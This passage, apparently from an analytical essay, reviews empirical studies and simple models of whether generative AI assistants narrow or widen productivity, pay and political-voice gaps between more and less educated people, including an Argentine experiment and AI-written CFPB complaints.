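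### Gaps within a job and gaps between education groups

The bottom half of the consultants at Boston Consulting Group is not disadvantaged by any ordinary standard, and everyone in Noy and Zhang's experiment had a college degree. Employers choose people who can do the job, so the weakest and strongest workers in the same occupation are usually much closer in skill than two people picked at random from the population. The company's regulatory lawyer and the woman beside the data centre probably differ more in skill, since no employer would have hired both to draft comments on rules.

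An AI tool can narrow differences in performance within an occupation and still leave the gap between education groups unchanged. Suppose graduates score between 70 and 90 on some task, people without degrees score between 40 and 60, and a tool lifts everyone to the top of their own group's range. Inequality within each group disappears, but the average gap between the groups stays at 30 points.

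The second kind of gap matters most for political influence and has been studied far less. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) believe their experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, is the first to compare education groups directly on the same AI-assisted task. They mention one related experiment, *No Great Equalizer* by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, which used a representative sample of working-age people in the UK. But in that experiment, without AI, people with more education did no better than others, so there was no education gap for AI to close.

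### A business problem in Argentina

Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 through survey companies in Argentina and ran the experiment online between September and November 2025. The lower-education group (520 people) had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree. The higher-education group (654 people) had completed more than half of a further degree, and most had finished it. Participants could earn gift cards worth up to about $18 for good work, roughly 15 times the hourly minimum wage.

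Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss at a café, a food-delivery service or a home-appliance shop. Something had gone wrong with the business, and an attached report contained text, a chart and a table. Participants had to answer three questions about the cause and propose a solution. The task required no outside knowledge. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4.1 on the same screen, with the report already loaded, and received a brief tutorial on how to use it. Using the assistant was optional, and 84 percent of this group used it.

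The researchers had another AI model score each reply ten times against a detailed rubric, with two-thirds of the marks for content and one-third for writing. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI, and the correlation between their marks and the model's was above 0.9.

The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Here, one unit is the standard deviation of scores among lower-education participants without AI, whose average is set at zero.

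| | Lower education | Higher education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task, with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up without AI, after working without it | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up without AI, after working with it | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

Without AI, the average higher-education participant did better than about 71 percent of the lower-education group, assuming a bell curve. When both groups had AI, the figure was about 56 percent. Access to the assistant closed three-quarters of the gap. Lower-education participants with AI also did much better than higher-education participants without it.

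The assistant narrowed the gap between the lower-education and higher-education groups by similar amounts in content and in writing. Without AI, 50 percent of the lower-education group and 65 percent of the higher-education group found the root cause of the problem. With AI, the shares were 84 and 88 percent.

Speed was an exception. The assistant saved higher-education participants about a minute and a half and lower-education participants about a minute, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

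The remaining gap of 0.139 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the margin of error also allows for a gap of about 0.3, more than half the original one. Narrowing of this size would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The 10-point maximum may have exaggerated it slightly, because people at the top of the scale cannot show any further gain. About 21 percent of higher-education participants with AI scored 9.75 or more, compared with 13 percent of lower-education participants.

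The experiment's design probably contributed to the levelling effect. Participants had to have a personal computer, a requirement that excluded more people from the lower-education group. They were also given the problem, the evidence and a reason to finish, although about a third of eligible people dropped out. By contrast, a citizen who wants to comment on a proposed rule must first learn that it exists and decide which of several hundred pages matter.

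### The test without AI

As soon as participants had sent their replies, the researchers took the assistant away and asked more questions. In one, the boss had not read the email yet and wanted to know the root cause. Two multiple-choice questions tested whether participants had understood the chart and remembered a fact from the report.

The follow-up put participants roughly in the position of someone who has submitted an AI-assisted letter to a council and then has to answer questions about it at a hearing. On average, those who had used AI did not know less about the work than those who had done it themselves, which is the usual worry. Lower-education participants who had used AI did better on the follow-up than those who had not, by 0.171 standard deviations, and higher-education participants did about the same either way.

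On the follow-up, however, the better educated were ahead by a statistically significant 0.200 standard deviations among people who had worked with AI. Their lead on the task itself, 0.139, had not been significant, but the two figures come from different tests and have overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them means little. A better comparison is with people who had never had the assistant, among whom the follow-up gap was 0.300. Working with AI reduced that gap by a third at most, and the reduction could be due to chance, whereas it reduced the gap on the task itself by three-quarters.

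How much people retained depended on how they had used the AI. Cruces and colleagues grouped the participants with AI access by how much of the task they had asked it to help with and how long they had spent. Those who asked for a lot of help scored almost two standard deviations above the baseline on the task, whether they worked quickly or slowly. On the follow-up, the slow ones scored 0.732 and the quick ones 0.065. The researchers did not assign people to work slowly or quickly, so part of this difference may reflect the kind of person who takes more time. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for education, age, gender, employment and work experience.

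### What the chat logs showed

The study also included records of participants' 471 conversations with the assistant. Both education groups used it about equally. They sent almost three messages on average, asked for help with about 61 percent of the parts of the task, and asked the assistant to draft the reply in two-thirds of cases. Little in these figures suggests that less educated people were reluctant to use the tool or unable to get help from it.

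The groups differed in how they used the assistant. Higher-education participants gave more detailed instructions about how to think through the problem. They were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request and 7.5 points more likely to work through the task in an organised sequence. Lower-education participants were 10 points more likely to paste the assistant's text into their reply unchanged, while higher-education participants more often paraphrased it or combined it with their own writing.

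These differences are modest and correlational. The better educated were also slightly more likely to have used AI before (77 percent compared with 68 percent), so practice may explain some of the apparent difference in skill. Still, the pattern resembles the second-level digital divide in internet use.

### Equal access combined with unequal use

The experiment gave both groups equal access, which the surveys of AI use show they do not have in ordinary life. A rough calculation combines the two. Measured in standard deviations, the lower-education group gained about 1.5 times as much from the assistant as the higher-education group did. If a share uH of the higher group and a share uL of the lower group use AI, and users gain as much as the participants in Argentina did, the gap between the group averages becomes

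gap = 0.548 + 0.834 × uH − 1.242 × uL

The gap is 0.14 when everybody uses AI, as in the experiment. It is 0.58, slightly wider than before anyone had AI, at the rates of personal use that NORC found in November 2025 (78 percent for graduates and 50 percent for people with a high-school education or less). It is 0.69 at NORC's rates for use at work (74 and 38 percent).

The gap between the groups therefore narrows only if less educated people use AI at more than about two-thirds the rate of better educated people. In the figures for personal use, they used it at 64 percent of that group's rate, just below the threshold. At that rate the gap widens, but a modest rise in their use would narrow it.

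The calculation combines American usage rates with Argentine gains, and the two sources define education groups differently. It also treats the effect of being offered the assistant as the effect of using it. Correcting for that would increase both gains by about the same factor and leave the two-thirds threshold almost unchanged. A harder problem is that people who avoid AI today might gain more or less from it than current users, and no survey can show which.

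### Studies in which stronger users gained more

Other studies have found that AI widens the gap in output between workers in the same job. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, listed ten recent studies by whether AI had narrowed or widened this gap. Seven found that it narrowed the gap, including the four early studies above and studies of advertising copy, legal work and taxi driving. The other three, on entrepreneurs, debaters and investment analysts, found that it widened the gap. The taxi study may not belong in the list, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the drivers' tool, which suggests routes with likely customers, as non-generative AI.

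The study of entrepreneurs is the most troubling of the exceptions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave business owners in Kenya access to an AI assistant that offered business advice, and compared them with a randomly chosen group without it. They measured revenues and profits instead of grading a piece of writing. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, the assistant had no significant effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment gained, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost.

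In most of the studies that found an amplifying or a levelling effect, everyone gained something, and the findings differ on who gained more. In Kenya, however, the weaker group ended up worse off than it would have been without the assistant. In the formula for the ratio of influence, a loss like this would make gL negative, so the gap would widen further as more people in group L took up AI. Encouraging use would then be the wrong remedy, at least without some help in telling good advice from bad.

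Roldan's study is the closest of these to political argument. *When GenAI Increases Inequality* reports an experiment at a university debating competition, where participants had to make a case and answer an opponent. Those with higher ability improved more with AI, which fits the idea that they were better at getting useful help from it. Much of what citizens do when they deal with government resembles debating more than drafting a press release. An objection to a planning decision, for example, has to anticipate the other side's reply, and the EPA advises commenters to do the same.

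But university debaters, like the consultants and programmers in the other studies, are a narrow group. AI may widen the gap between good and very good debaters and still narrow the gap between debaters and everyone else. Neither the Kenyan experiment nor the debating one compared people with different levels of education.

The evidence on programmers conflicts. Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is Using AI to Code?* (2026), used data on more than 160,000 software developers and found that productivity gains were concentrated among experienced developers, with little evidence that early-career developers benefited. Cui and colleagues found the reverse in their three company trials.

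The company trials assigned Copilot at random, so developers with it should have been much like those without it, whereas developers who choose to use AI may differ in ways that also affect their output. But the trials were noisy and covered only three large employers, while Daniotti and colleagues studied over thirty times as many people, well beyond those companies. On this evidence, the direction of the effect for programmers is unsettled.

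Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT allowed another kind of test, because it took the tool away from people who already had it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) examined activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, the difference is the ban's effect.

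It is unclear whether the study of the ChatGPT ban shows AI widening or narrowing the gap between more and less experienced users. Cruces and colleagues place it among the studies in which AI favoured more experienced users, but they also say that productivity differences widened in favour of experienced users after the ban. If losing ChatGPT widened the gap, then having it must have been narrowing the gap, which would make AI an equalizer in this study. Benzell and Myers cite the study as reporting effects on inequality but leave it out of their list of ten. It is safer not to count it as evidence for either side.

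One proposed explanation for the differing findings is the date of the studies. Benzell and Myers quote a June 2025 article in *The Economist*, which concluded that early studies had suggested benefits for weaker performers, while newer studies of more complex tasks favoured stronger performers. The Argentine experiment does not fit this explanation, because it took place later and found a large levelling effect. Its task was also fairly demanding, since half of the lower-education participants could not find the root cause without help. The kind of task and the skills it requires probably matter more than the year.

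### Chat assistants and AI agents

Nearly all the experiments here tested assistants that respond to a person, who then decides what to do with the response. The consultants and the participants in Argentina used chat windows, the support workers received suggested replies, and the programmers received suggested lines of code.

The newest workplace experiment of this kind, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), tested an assistant that helped customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba identify a customer's problem and propose a solution. Staff with the assistant replied faster and took a larger part in the conversation, even at later stages when they no longer had its help. Customers sent fewer pictures, which suggests that they had less work. The experiment adds to the evidence that assistants raise productivity, but it doesn't show who gains more.

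This experiment and the Argentine one are the two most recent described here, and neither tests an AI agent. Their results therefore cannot be applied to the company that sets fifty agents to work on a proposed rule. Agents might narrow the gap between users more than the tools tested, because they leave less for the user to do. But better-educated participants had an advantage in giving specific instructions, and if that advantage matters more when instructions start hours of unsupervised work, agents might narrow the gap less.

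The models are also old, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, and all are far less capable than those on sale in late 2026. Cruces and colleagues caution that their finding reflects one generation of AI and that the balance between the two groups could shift as models improve.

| Study | Task | Population | Model or tool | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Short professional writing | 453 professionals with degrees (444 in the working paper) | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Weaker performers in quality; similar savings in time |
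| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Customer support by chat | 5,172 support workers at one company | Assistant built on GPT-3 | Less skilled and newer workers |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Product development and marketing | 758 consultants at one firm | GPT-4 | Bottom half (31%, against 11% for the top half) |
| Cui and colleagues | Programming | 4,867 developers at three companies | GitHub Copilot | Less experienced developers |
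| Cruces and colleagues | Diagnosing a business problem and writing a reply | 1,174 adults in Argentina | GPT-4.1 | People with less education |
| Otis and colleagues | Running a small business | Entrepreneurs in Kenya | AI business assistant | Stronger performers; weaker ones lost |
| Roldan | Competitive debating | University debaters | Generative AI | Debaters of higher ability |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Programming | More than 160,000 developers | Generative AI for coding | Experienced developers |
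| Kreitmeir and Raschky | Programming before and after a ban | GitHub users affected by Italy's ban | ChatGPT | Unclear |
| *Generative AI in Action* | Customer service by chat | Staff at Alibaba | Generative AI assistant | No comparison by skill |

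## Why AI narrows some gaps and widens others

One AI assistant helped the weakest customer-support workers most, while another helped stronger business owners in Kenya and left weaker ones worse off. Economists try to explain such differences by how AI combines with a person's existing skill. AI may add the same amount to everyone's work, multiply what each person can do, or help only those who notice its mistakes.

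### Adding, multiplying and checking

Suppose one worker produces 4 units of work a day and another produces 8. If AI adds 4 units to each worker's output, they produce 8 and 12, and the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5. If AI instead multiplies each worker's output by 1.5, they produce 6 and 12. The ratio stays at 2 but the difference grows from 4 units to 6, so whether the gap has widened depends on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference.

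For the checking case, suppose AI adds 4 units when its draft is sound, but a bad draft makes the whole day's work worthless unless the worker notices it. The stronger worker spots every bad draft, throws it away and produces the usual 8 units, while the weaker worker spots none. If a share e of drafts is bad, the stronger worker averages 12 − 4e units and the weaker one averages 8 × (1 − e).

| Share of bad drafts | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Ratio |
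|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| One in ten | 7.2 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| One in three | 5.3 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| One in two | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Two in three | 2.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 |

In this invented example, AI narrows the ratio as long as fewer than a third of drafts are bad. If half are bad, only the stronger worker gains, and if more than half are, the weaker one would do better without AI, like the struggling business owners in Kenya. Better models should therefore narrow the gap on more tasks, unless the remaining errors are also harder to spot.

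Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, argue that generative AI mostly adds the same amount to a worker's output on a task, regardless of the worker's skill. A novice and an expert who ask the same AI model for a draft get equally good drafts, so the expert's only advantage is in editing. They expect the opposite in work such as medical diagnosis and complex legal strategy, where AI strengthens an experienced person's judgement but cannot replace it.

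The trials do not fit the additive model as well as Chen and Meng suggest. If AI added the same amount to everyone's performance, the best workers in the customer-support study they cite would have gained as many solved problems per hour as the worst, but the best gained almost nothing. In Argentina, the gap between education groups would have stayed the same, but it shrank by three-quarters. In both cases, AI seems to have replaced some of the skill that had made people's performance differ.

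### How inequality can fall and then rise

Benzell and Myers modeled that kind of replacement. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker hands a task to AI only if AI does it better. In the simplest version, output is the square root of the product of the results on the two tasks, so a weak result on either one limits output.

Suppose the tasks are research and writing. One worker has a skill of 4 at both and the other a skill of 8 at both, and the AI can do only the writing.

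| AI's writing skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 11.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 1.4 |

At first only the weaker worker uses the AI, so the gap shrinks. Once the AI writes better than both workers, both use it, and they differ only in research. Each further improvement in the AI's writing then helps the better researcher more. Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the difference in output, which in this example ends up larger than it was before AI. The ratio of the workers' outputs falls and then stays constant. It would climb back towards 2 if good writing made up less easily for poor research. The formula for political influence uses ratios, so a trial that finds a growing difference in output does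 not necessarily show that the ratio of influence is growing.

The example also assumes that the better researcher is the better writer. Suppose instead that the data-centre company's engineer knows generators thoroughly but writes badly, while a less productive colleague writes well. A writing tool then helps the engineer first, and the productivity gap between them widens from the start.

Whether narrowing or widening is more common depends on the setting. Benzell and Myers suggest that most trials have found a levelling effect because people who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, and because AI was better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the best. Among 1,618 employed Americans, they found a correlation of 0.61 between mathematical and verbal scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, and the correlation was not negative in any industry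 or occupation.

Skills that go together in the population can be negatively correlated inside a firm. If an employer hires people who are about equally productive overall, those who are stronger on one task will tend to be weaker on another. A tool that widens the gap among colleagues might therefore narrow it across the population, which is another reason not to infer political effects directly from workplace trials.

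If models newer than those in the trials write better than the best participants did, writing has already reached the second phase, in which who is ahead depends on the tasks that AI does not do. For someone commenting on a proposed rule, these might be finding facts the agency lacks and judging which objection it must legally answer. Benzell and Myers find that equality comes fastest when AI improves at all the tasks in a job together, so an AI that could also research the law would help the weaker commenter more than one that only wrote better.

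### What happens when people delegate to agents

Choosing which tasks to hand over to AI is itself a skill. Benzell and Myers assume that people delegate only when AI is better than they are, but acknowledge that participants in some trials did worse with AI than without it. The consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer to the brand-strategy case made the mistake of delegating a task that AI did badly.

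AI agents could narrow or widen these gaps. They leave less for the user to do, which helps to narrow them, but the user also sees less of the work along the way and has more to check at the end. In the checking example, that raises the share of bad drafts that a weak checker lets through.

The assumption that AI adds the same amount for everyone is also weaker when some users run more agents than others. If each agent adds 4 units, a resident with one agent goes from 4 units to 8, while a firm with ten goes from 8 to 48. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 6. In practice the agents' work would overlap and the firm would gain less, but AI narrows the ratio only when the amounts it adds are similar.

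### Whether the gains last without the tool

Several experiments have tested people after they lost access to an AI tool, and in most of them, these people did worse than people who had never had it.

Bastani and colleagues ran one of the largest such experiments, with nearly 1,000 mathematics pupils at a Turkish high school. It covered about fifty classes over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to the business-school publication Knowledge at Wharton.

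KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems than the textbook group but scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI. GPT Tutor's hints prevented this harm, but pupils who used it did no better or worse on the test than the textbook group, even though they had solved 127 percent more practice problems.

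In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, a set of ready-made code, and gave half of them an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. They also did not complete the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so the result runs against its commercial interest.

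The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think that developers without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. If so, relying on AI can weaken the ability to find errors, which determines who benefits from unreliable AI. They also expect the loss of skill to be larger with agents, because users spend less time working out what to ask.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the developers used the assistant. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent, about the same as people without AI, and worked nearly as fast as the first group. These groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach.

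Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans for three online experiments. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had a GPT-5 assistant that had the solutions in advance. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave participants three more problems. Anyone could skip a problem without penalty.

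| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could solve three without understanding fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, and the loss shrank from 17 points to 6, with no significant difference in skipping. In that experiment, 61 percent of AI users said they mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent,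 almost the same as people who had never had AI.

However, some results showed no loss of skill, including those from the follow-up in Argentina and the outages in the customer-support study. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, found a learning gain of 17 percent with hints written by ChatGPT and about 2 percent without help.

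Differences in design may explain much of the conflict. The follow-up in Argentina asked about a problem participants had just worked on, whereas Liu and colleagues set new ones. Participants in Argentina could also earn more for good answers, while Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same, which gave people little reason to persist. All these tests measured effects soon after people had used AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for longer-term effects and found that newer cohorts practise differently, in a way consistent with AI use, but could not establish that AI was the cause.

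The effect of skill loss on inequality depends on who loses skill. In the additive example, suppose the weaker worker stops practising and slips from 4 units to 3 while the stronger stays at 8. With AI they produce 7 and 12, a ratio of 1.7, which is still lower than the ratio of 2 before AI. Without AI they produce 3 and 8, a ratio of 2.7. The experiments do not show that less skilled people lose more skill in this way. The closest evidence comes from Argentina, where less educated participants more often pasted in the assistant's text unchanged, but even they showed no loss.

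### Why equal performance need not mean equal pay

Pay and position also affect political influence. AI may not make either more equal, even if it narrows differences in how well people work, because an employer who can get good work from novices using AI may need fewer of them.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the top two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the top group was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

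Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it to support their own work. Employers in exposed occupations are therefore hiring fewer inexperienced workers, the group that gained most from AI in the customer-support and programming trials.

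Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole divergence. In their main comparison, young workers' employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The difference shrinks to 9 points after they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT appeared. For 2022 to 2024, a national survey shows a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain. Total employment in the payroll data rose by 6 percent, so there is no sign of general job loss.

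In Beijing, the most educated appear to have lost ground. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 to compare neighbourhoods by how exposed their jobs had been to AI in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages fell by about 14 percent relative to less exposed neighbourhoods for each standard deviation of exposure, after allowing for regulation of technology firms, the pandemic recovery and the property slump. The effect was weaker in 2024 and no longer statistically significant.

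He and colleagues also report that exposure was associated with higher wages for less educated workers and lower wages for people with master's degrees or more. That would narrow the pay gap, partly by lowering wages at the top. But this part of the study is much weaker. The same regression implies that wages halve when a neighbourhood's population grows by 1 percent, which suggests a fault in the model or the data. When the researchers tested the role of education with their stronger before-and-after design, the result was not significant.

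The American and Chinese findings may be compatible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what people learn from books and courses more easily than what they learn through practice. If so, a degree would lose more of its value than experience would. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a related possibility, in which AI replaces mid-level skills. In that model, basic skill still pays because people need it to direct AI, and advanced expertise still earns a premium. The gap between novices and competent workers could then shrink while both fall further behind experts.

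Owners could also gain at the expense of workers in general. Chen and Meng argue that when AI makes people's work more alike, skill earns less and the money goes to whoever owns what AI cannot copy, such as private data, computing power and access to customers. Few people own these assets, so total inequality can rise while workers become more equal. In their model, the outcome depends on whether AI is a cheap commodity or a proprietary advantage, how concentrated ownership is and how much firms share their profits with staff. They describe a possible mechanism and do not predict whether inequality will rise or fall.

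They also predict that employers will rely more on credentials, because employers can no longer tell from a good report whether its author is skilled or merely has a good AI tool. Nobody has yet tested this prediction. Officials who receive many competent letters could face the same difficulty and might give more weight to the sender's affiliation.

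## Whether AI strengthens the political voice of ordinary people

AI can help people write better complaints and letters, and some evidence suggests that people who would otherwise have done badly are especially likely to use it. Researchers know much less about whether AI leads people who would not otherwise have written to do so.

### Why people take part in politics

The political scientists Verba, Schlozman and Brady interviewed about 2,500 Americans for *Voice and Equality* (1995), a standard work on political participation. They concluded that people don't take part because they can't, they don't want to, or nobody asked them. Their theory, the civic voluntarism model, therefore explains participation by resources, motivation and recruitment.

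Resources are time, money and civic skills, such as writing a letter, speaking in public or running a meeting. People practise these skills at school, at work, in voluntary groups and in churches. Verba and colleagues found that rich and poor people had similar amounts of free time, but that jobs offering practice in these skills went mostly to the educated. Motivation includes an interest in politics and a belief that officials will listen. Recruitment means that a friend, a colleague or an organisation asks someone to take part.

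A chatbot can supply some of the resources. It can draft a letter, explain a form and save time. In Noy and Zhang's study, professionals who used one finished short writing tasks about ten minutes sooner. It is less help to someone speaking at a hearing, and it cannot pay for a campaign donation. Motivation and recruitment are harder to supply, because a chatbot normally responds only to subjects its user raises. If this model of participation is right, AI should help most when people already have a reason to write and lack only skill or time, as is usually the case for people complaining about their bank.

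### Complaints to a financial regulator

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies, which have to respond. They may offer a refund, correct a record or simply explain what happened.

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. It counted a complaint as AI-written only if commercial software estimated at least a 99 percent probability that AI wrote it. The share of complaints counted as AI-written rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8 percent by March 2024.

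The comparison of outcomes covers the 244,407 complaints filed after the release that the software rated as clearly AI-written or clearly human-written. Companies gave monetary or other relief in 49.3 percent of the AI-written cases and 39.9 percent of the human-written ones. AI may not have caused that difference, because people who used it might have had stronger cases or been more persistent.

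Shin and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect the outcome only by changing how likely people are to use AI. They used the share of households in the complainant's zip code with internet access and the share of residents there who speak a language other than English at home. Internet access makes a chatbot easier to use, and people who are less comfortable in English have more reason to use one. Both figures date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

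The first step in the calculation uses these two features, along with the area's income and education and the type of complaint, to predict how likely each complaint is to be AI-written. The second compares outcomes while adjusting for how far each person's use of AI differed from the prediction. Someone who used AI despite a low predicted likelihood probably has traits that the data do not record, and the adjustment is meant to stop those traits from distorting the result. By this estimate, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9), which is about a sixth of the relief rate for human-written complaints.

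The same adjustment indicated that, without AI, the people who used it would have been less likely than others to get relief. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI acts as an "equalizer".

All this assumes that internet access and home language affect relief only through the use of AI. Shin and colleagues tested this assumption on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and neither predicted relief. That supports the assumption, although something else could have changed in those areas after 2022. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Shin and colleagues acknowledged that the method cannot account for every unobserved difference between people, so they also ran experiments.

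In the first experiment, 301 people imagined handling complaints for a financial company. Each read five real complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. The edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher than the originals. The result was almost the same in a second group of 303 people, all of whom had degrees and had worked in finance. In a third experiment, with 406 people, the edited complaints did not exceed the originals in length, and the difference fell to 0.17 points.

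In a pilot study, real complaints that had won money scored 0.53 points higher than those that had not, and better presentation alone raised scores by a third to three-fifths as much. This is good news for people who have a strong case but write badly, though it is less reassuring about how companies judge complaints. Companies may also discount polished writing once they know anyone can produce it.

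The word "equalizer" also needs qualification. The analysis estimates one average effect of AI on relief, so it does not show that disadvantaged people gained more from using it. The levelling arises because people who would have been less likely to get relief without AI were more likely to use it. These people were not necessarily poor or less educated, because the model already controlled for the income and education of their area, and their lower chance of relief came from something the data do not record.

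### AI use in less educated areas

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, provide more direct evidence on education. They estimated how much of the text in 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was written or substantially changed by AI, without classifying each complaint. In the third quarter of 2024, the share was 19.9 percent in areas where the proportion of bachelor's degree holders was below the state median and 17.4 percent in areas where it was above. The gap was slightly larger among highly urban areas, at 21.4 percent compared with 17.8 percent. But the share was much lower in less urban areas than in highly urban ones, at 10.9 percent compared with 18.2 percent.

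This finding is the opposite of the pattern in surveys of general AI use, where graduates use AI more. However, it compares areas rather than people, so the residents of a less educated area who use AI to complain could be the best educated people there.

The difference is too small to change much, even if these shares are the true rates of AI use in the two kinds of area. If AI makes every user a sixth more effective, the formula for the ratio of influence gives a fall of about 0.4 percent, in favour of the less educated areas.

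### Who uses AI to write to others

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) surveyed 647 US adults online in November 2024 and found that people with higher incomes used AI more for writing to others. Those with household incomes over $100,000 used it to write or edit messages on 2.8 of the previous 14 days, compared with 1.9 days for those with incomes below $50,000. Yet the two groups used AI for any purpose on almost the same number of days (3.8 and 3.5).

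Use of AI for messages also rose with education, though the correlation was weak (0.18). People with professional or doctoral degrees used it for messages nearly twice as often as people without a college degree, but the sample included only 24 people with professional or doctoral degrees.

These results may be compatible with those from the complaints. Many messages are for work, and people with professional jobs write more of those. People complain about a wrongful bank charge because they have a grievance and money at stake, whatever their job. Less educated people may therefore turn to AI as readily as anyone else once they have a reason to write. That would fit the civic voluntarism model, but nobody has tested it by following the same people across both kinds of writing.

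### Who uses AI for politics

Few people use chatbots to follow elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026, less than a month before the midterm elections. Earlier that year, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13 percent of adults got news from chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 13 percent of eligible voters in Britain used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election.

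Interest in using chatbots to learn about candidates extends beyond the people who already have the most influence. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, in the newsletter caucusai (2026), reports on a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 percent of whom said they were likely to use a chatbot for this purpose. The share was higher among voters under 35 (21 percent) than among those over 65 (8 percent), and higher among voters of colour (21 percent) than among white voters (12 percent). Young people vote less than older people, so AI could help to narrow that gap. But voters who were undecided about Congress, and who might have had the most use for the information, were less likely to plan to ask a chatbot (9 percent) than those who had chosen a party.

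None of these figures is broken down by income or education, and none covers contact with officials. Records of what people type into chatbots offer some clues about the second. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million publicly available conversations from 2023 to 2025. About 3.9 percent touched on politics, which Zu defined broadly enough to include courts and government services. The messages on political subjects had these purposes:

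| Purpose of the message | Share of political messages |
|---|---|
| Finding information or an explanation | 64.7% |
| Writing or editing text | 13.0% |
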